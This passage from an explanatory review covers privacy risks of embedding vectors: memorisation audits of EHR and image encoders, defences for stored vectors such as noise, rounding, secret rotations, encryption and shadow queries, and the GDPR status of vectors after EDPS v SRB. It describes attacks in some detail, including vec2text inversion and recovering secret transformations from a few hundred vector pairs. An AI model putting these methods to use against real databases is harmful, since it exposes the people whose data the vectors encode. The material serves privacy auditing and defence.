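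Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added a random letter, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. The letter is unrelated to the patient's health, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. A model trained on 228,508 patients recovered the letter with an AUC of 0.549 for those patients and 0.500 for patients left out of training. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000 on those patients and 0.500 on others.

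These models predict the next entry in a record, so the results don't apply directly to ECG encoders, but they show that a model can memorise a small group of patients almost perfectly. The high scores on BUTQDB and CHFDB could therefore reflect memorisation, but the ECG study can't separate that from the effect of differences between the collections.

### Déjà vu in photographs

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, had already found a way to make this separation for image encoders. They divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into three parts. One part trained the encoder under test, another trained a reference encoder in the same way, and the third served as public photographs. For each training photograph of the encoder under test, they then took three steps:

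1. They cut out the largest piece of background that didn't overlap the labelled object.
2. They encoded this piece and found the public photographs with the closest vectors.
3. They guessed the missing object from the labels of those photographs.

The attack can work because these encoders learn to give similar vectors to different pieces of the same photograph. The vector for a patch of water may therefore be close to the vector for the swan next to it. In one example, the patch showed only water, but an image generator working from the vectors produced a black swan, the bird in the original photograph.

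A correct guess doesn't prove memorisation, because someone who sees a basketball player can guess that there is a ball. The reference encoder is needed for comparison. It was trained on similar photographs but not on the one in question, so it can guess the object only from general patterns or by luck. When a piece of background included part of a concrete structure, both encoders pointed to a dam. When another piece showed only water, the reference encoder pointed to sea turtles and submarines, while the encoder trained on the photograph still pointed to dams.

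With a training method called VICReg, the encoder under test got the object right and the reference encoder got it wrong for more than 15% of photographs. The reverse happened for less than 5%, which must be luck. Luck should help both encoders about equally, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that the encoder under test had memorised at least 10% of its training photographs. An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust, because guesses were right almost 95% of the time on the 1% of photographs where the nearest neighbours agreed most.

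Meehan and colleagues compared training methods by the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the most confident fifth of their guesses. The difference was over 30 percentage points for VICReg but only 10 for SimCLR, the method that gave perfect scores on two ECG collections. Training VICReg for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 250 tripled the difference. A standard test for overfitting, which compares a classifier's accuracy on training and new photographs, didn't detect this increase.

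The attacker needs part of the exact training photograph, which limits the practical threat. The design would also work for ECGs. An auditor could split one hospital's patients into two groups, train an encoder on each, and run the same attack on both encoders.

### What later studies found

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the test to encoders trained on images and captions. Even after training on 50 million pairs, these encoders retained more information about the objects in their training images than the captions and general patterns could explain. *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that the test considers only objects, so it misses other memorised details such as their arrangement, and that it needs a public dataset similar to the training data.

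Training a second encoder often takes too much compute. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the second encoder with a simpler classifier that learns which objects usually appear with which backgrounds. They could then test published encoders, which had memorised less than encoders of the same types trained on 300,000 photographs. They suggest that the larger training sets helped reduce memorisation, but Meehan and colleagues had seen almost no effect of training-set size between 100,000 and 500,000 photographs.

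The simpler test gives similar averages but is less reliable for individual photographs. Different reference models gave the same result only about 40% of the time when used to check whether general patterns could explain a correct guess. Whether a photograph counts as memorised might therefore depend on the audit.

Masked reconstruction leaked least through ECG embeddings, but *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found that masked autoencoders, which are trained this way, had much worse (higher) déjà vu scores on photographs than other methods. The paper suggests that hiding large parts of a picture teaches the network to link fragments of background with the object. Its own measure of memorisation didn't show the same pattern, so the ranking of training methods may depend on the test.

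## Protections for stored vectors and their legal status

Changing the stored vectors can limit what a thief, or a curious company that hosts the database, learns about the people whose data the vectors encode. It can't undo what the encoder has memorised about the people in its training data. Protecting the vectors is difficult because search requires knowing which ones are close together, and many attacks need little more than that.

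| Protection | What it hides in the stored vectors | What stays visible | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Fine detail | The general subject | Gets worse as noise increases |
| Rounding | Some fine detail | Nearly all similarities | Almost none |
| Secret rotation | Coordinates | All similarities | None |
| Distance-preserving encryption | Coordinates and exact distances | Approximate similarities | Small loss |
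| Shadow queries | The document's own vector | Questions the document answers | Varies by collection |
| Encryption that hides similarities | Coordinates and similarities | Sometimes, which records a search returns | Little or no loss of quality, but slower |
| Access control | Nothing, once an intruder gets in | Everything | None |

Removing a trait such as gender, or averaging a page's vectors, hides less than most of these methods but can be combined with them.

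### Noise

The formal version of adding noise is metric differential privacy. Let M be the procedure that adds the noise, x and x′ two original vectors, and d(x, x′) the distance between them. M satisfies the definition if, for every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker is deciding between two texts. With ε = 10 and a distance of 0.1 between the texts, seeing the noisy vector can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7. At a distance of 1, the limit is about 22,000, which offers almost no protection. The definition therefore protects small differences, such as a changed name, much better than the general subject. Ordinary local differential privacy applies the same limit, e^ε, to every pair of texts, however different. This usually takes so much noise that the vectors become much less useful.

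Generalised Laplace noise satisfies the metric definition. It spreads equally in all directions, and the probability density of a noise vector z is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, instead aim the noise at what the owner wants to hide. Their method, SPARSE, has three steps:

1. The owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases, collects sentences that contain them, and makes a copy of each sentence without those words.
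2. A classifier learns to tell the originals' vectors from the copies' vectors using as few coordinates as possible. Each coordinate gets a weight that reflects how much it helps.
3. The owner adds more noise to coordinates with high weights and less to the others.

Tsai and colleagues tested SPARSE on six standard collections, on a set of texts with labelled personal details, and on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. The table shows results for two of the six: STS12, which tests how well vectors capture sentence similarity, and FIQA, which tests searches for answers to financial questions. Leakage is vec2text's accuracy in predicting sensitive words. Usefulness is the standard score for each task, out of 100.

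| Collection and ε | Leakage, ordinary noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Usefulness, ordinary noise | Usefulness, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12, ε = 5 | 7% | 4% | 29 | 34 |
| STS12, ε = 10 | 22% | 19% | 61 | 65 |
| STS12, ε = 20 | 38% | 37% | 72 | 73 |
| STS12, no noise | 60% | 60% | 74 | 74 |
| FIQA, ε = 5 | 13% | 8% | 11 | 15 |
| FIQA, ε = 10 | 35% | 32% | 22 | 23 |
| FIQA, ε = 20 | 56% | 53% | 32 | 33 |
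| FIQA, no noise | 77% | 77% | 34 | 34 |

At ε = 20, search quality on FIQA barely drops, but vec2text still recovers more than half the sensitive words. At ε = 10, it recovers about a third, but search quality also falls by about a third. SPARSE improves both figures slightly, but the choice of ε matters far more. Better targeting might help, since a version that used the attack model to find the sensitive coordinates reduced leakage on STS12 to 12% at ε = 10.

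Noise disrupted vec2text more than the other two attacks that Tsai and colleagues tried. Without noise, vec2text recovered 60% of the sensitive words in STS12, the word-set attack by Song and Raghunathan recovered 53%, and the GPT-2 attack by Li and colleagues recovered 25%. Ordinary noise at ε = 10 reduced these figures to 22%, 33% and 21%, and SPARSE reduced them to 19%, 30% and 16%. In both cases the word-set attack recovered the most, so an owner who tested only vec2text would underestimate the leak.

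On the clinical notes, ordinary noise at ε = 10 reduced the leakage of patients' sex from 88% to 43%, and SPARSE reduced it to 28%. Both rates are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The measure depends on whether the attack produces the right word, and a probe that only had to choose between the two sexes might do much better. The results therefore don't show that the noisy vectors hide a patient's sex.

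The formal guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Under the formula, the noise has an average length equal to the number of coordinates divided by ε. For 768 coordinates and ε = 10, this is about 77, which would overwhelm a vector of length 1. Since the noisy vectors remained useful, either the original vectors were much longer than 1 or the noise was scaled down, and either would weaken the guarantee. SPARSE weakens it further for coordinates with a weight of zero, which get only a thousandth of the ordinary noise. For texts whose vectors differ only in those coordinates, the exponent in the definition can be 1,000 times larger.

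### Rounding

In their replication of vec2text, Seputis, Li and colleagues also stored each coordinate as an 8-bit whole number, which changes it by at most about 0.4% of the vector's largest coordinate. On five collections, search quality (NDCG) changed by no more than 0.005, while vec2text's BLEU scores fell from 36–63 to 16–27. Adding random noise also worked, and worked best at a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, but too much noise can badly damage search.

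The drop may mainly show that this particular inverter fails when vectors change slightly. A rounded vector of 768 numbers still holds 6,144 bits, about 12 times as many as a text of 32 tokens needs. An attacker could round the vectors of public texts in the same way and train a new inverter on them. Seputis, Li and colleagues warn of this attack but did not test it.

### Secret rotations

A secret rotation changes the coordinates without losing any information. The owner chooses a random rotation R, stores Rx instead of x, and applies R to every query q. Because rotations preserve lengths and angles,

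(Rx) · (Rq) = x · q

and every search returns the same results as before. An attacker can't run vec2text on the rotated vectors directly, because it learned from unrotated ones.

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption also changes the similarities slightly. The version that Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* scales the vectors, shuffles their coordinates with a secret key and adds a small random shift. A document that is clearly closer to the query than another stays closer, but near-ties can change order. Searches still returned 96% to 97% of the original top ten results. Secret scaling alone would give no protection, because an attacker can remove it by giving every vector a length of 1.

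Since both methods preserve most similarities, several attacks remain possible:

- With only the vectors, an attacker can group similar records, or guess friendships by linking each member of a network to the nearest others.
- With a list of almost the same people, an attacker can try graph matching.
- With tens of thousands of vectors and public texts on the same mix of subjects, an attacker may be able to recover a rotation without any known pairs, as mini-vec2vec did. This should be easier if the owner rotated vectors from a public encoder, because the two sets then have exactly the same geometry.
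- With enough original vectors and their protected versions, an attacker can calculate the transformation directly.

### Geometric access control

Nouyep and colleagues measured how many pairs the last of these attacks needs. They studied systems that apply a different secret transformation to each group of documents, so that a user's query finds only documents from groups the user may search.

One system adds a coordinate to each vector for every group. A vector has the value M in its own group's coordinate and 0 in the other groups' coordinates. Before rescaling, a query q and a document x from the same group score x · q + M², which is at least M² − 1. A document from another group scores at most 1. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one.

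Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods on a medical collection with nine groups. Without protection, every search returned at least one forbidden passage, and 86% of all results were forbidden. All three methods reduced both figures to zero. But an ordinary filter that removed forbidden documents before ranking gave the same search quality, so transforming the vectors isn't necessary just to keep users out of one another's documents.

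The table shows how many pairs an attacker needed to recover the original vectors or to forge a query for a group the attacker is not allowed to search. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced at least 80% of the top ten results that the true transformation would give.

| Method | Numbers per vector | Pairs to recover vectors | Pairs to forge queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (rotation, distortion and noise) | 384 | 300 | 500 |
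| Trans-RAG | 1,024 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Extra coordinate and shared rotation | 384 | 300 | 300 |
| Extra coordinate and shared rotation | 1,024 | 300 | 300 |
| Distance-preserving encryption | 384 | 300 | 500 |
| Distance-preserving encryption | 1,024 | 400 | 1,200 |

Longer vectors don't make recovery much harder, probably because embeddings vary mainly in relatively few directions. For the encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Forging a query that finds the group's genuine protected vectors requires a more accurate estimate of the whole transformation. The method with a shared rotation is an exception, because a user can learn the rotation from their own group's pairs and then needs only one pair from the other group.

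Pairs from a forbidden group are hard to get, and Nouyep and colleagues assume that the attacker colludes with the host. Forgery also requires sending queries without going through the owner's server, so the owner can block forgery by authenticating transformed queries.

The host doesn't need any pairs to tell which vectors belong to the same group. A standard clustering method recovered the groups with a score of at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect. On unprotected vectors, it scored about 0. Embeddings lie around a common average, and each secret key moves this average to a different place. Subtracting the average before applying the key might make the groups harder to recognise.

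### Encryption that hides similarities

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. In a simple version, the server can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. From an encrypted vector x and a readable query q, it can therefore calculate an encrypted version of

x · q = x₁q₁ + x₂q₂ + … + xₙqₙ

which only the holder of the key can read. Other versions can encrypt the query too.

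The main drawback of encrypted search is how much computing it requires. The server can't determine which vectors are close, so it can't use an ordinary index to skip most of the collection, and each operation on encrypted numbers takes much more computation. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that encrypted search may be preferable to transformations when confidentiality is a main requirement.

Encryption doesn't stop attacks that use what the system reveals afterwards, such as which records a search returns or exact similarity scores.

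### Shadow queries

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* proposes replacing each document's vector with the vectors of ten queries that the document could answer. A language model writes the queries, and the owner stores their vectors in random order. When a user's search matches one of them, a table maps that vector to the document. For an abstract about TSPAN7, a protein studied in multiple myeloma, one of the ten queries is whether producing more of the protein reduces the tumour burden.

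Across ten collections, the effect on search quality (NDCG) ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. With noise at a standard deviation of 0.01, NDCG changed by at most 0.013. Vec2text's reconstructions averaged 0.27 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with the original document, compared with about 0.40 with noise.

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for the ten vectors that belong together, reconstruct the queries and have a language model piece together the document. This raised the average score to 0.34, and on three of the ten collections the attack scored higher than vec2text did against noise. The comparison still favours shadow queries, because it didn't include an attacker who had adapted to the noise.

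ROUGE-1 may also understate the leak. A query asking for Anna Weber's HIV test result shares few words with her medical record but reveals something sensitive. On average, a document's ten queries together contained between 48% and 80% of its words, depending on the collection. A thief who also obtained the table linking queries to documents would know which queries belong together.

### Access control and deletion

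For most owners, a login requirement and correct permissions matter more than any of these methods, because vector databases usually store readable text next to the vectors. An owner can label each document with the users who may see it, or give each group of users a separate index. Neither measure stops the host, or an intruder with full access, from reading the vectors.

Deleting a vector removes the leak only if the owner also deletes backups and other copies. Even then, the remaining members' vectors in a social network can reveal a deleted member's friends. An encoder trained on someone's data may also need retraining.

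### What counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means, such as singling out, that the holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering cost, time and technology. The data doesn't have to be readable by a human, so a vector can be personal data even if it looks like random numbers.

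Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A face recognition template fits this definition. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It also restricts the processing of health data and of data that reveal racial origin, political opinions or religious beliefs.

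How these rules apply to other vectors is a matter of interpretation. A sound vector may identify a speaker, but a company that uses it only to detect breaking glass isn't processing it to identify anyone. If a probe can predict religion from a recommender's user vector slightly better than chance, it is debatable whether the vector "reveals" religion.

### EDPS v SRB

In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the EU considered when coded data are personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*) and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor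 (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that it would share comments with Deloitte.

The EU Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) adds that the Court found that personal opinions necessarily relate to a person, and that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The sender therefore can't avoid this duty by arguing that the recipient won't know who those people are.

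The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the amendment, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if someone else could.

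In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the law should define what personal data is, not what it isn't. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that pseudonymisation should reduce risk without suggesting that the data may fall outside the GDPR.

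The member states rejected the new definition and kept the current one in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position also clarifies pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable, and adds safeguards to a proposed exception for biometric verification. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament agrees its own position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org's coverage of the *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing definition remains in force.

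### A host without the encoder

Suppose a company stores vectors for a hospital, and the hospital keeps the encoder, the patients' notes and their names. The vectors are personal data for the hospital because it can link each one to a patient. The hospital also has to tell patients who will receive their data. If the company's database also contains readable notes or names, the company clearly holds personal data too. These points follow directly from the GDPR and the judgment.

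Whether the vectors alone are personal data for the host is a matter of interpretation. The SRB's codes were random, so nobody could work out a name from a code without the SRB's list. But an encoder calculates a vector from the note itself, so the host may be able to recover a name from the vector without the hospital's help.

If the hospital uses a public or commercial encoder, the host can probably run it too. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes, which is a strong argument that the vectors are personal data. A secret rotation weakens this argument only if the host is unlikely to be able to undo it.

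The host has a better case that the vectors aren't personal data in its hands if the encoder is private. Attackers can translate vectors from unknown encoders, but in tests on medical records, translation lost most of the medical content. The answer could change as attacks improve, because Recital 26 takes technological developments into account. The Commission's definition would have focused on the host's own abilities, but it wouldn't have removed this uncertainty. It is also debatable whether a host that can't identify anyone still has a data processor's duties under Article 28, which governs companies that handle personal data for others.

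The host's argument is weaker for face templates. Each template singles out one person by design, and a host that obtained labelled templates from the same encoder could match them to the ones it stores without running the encoder.
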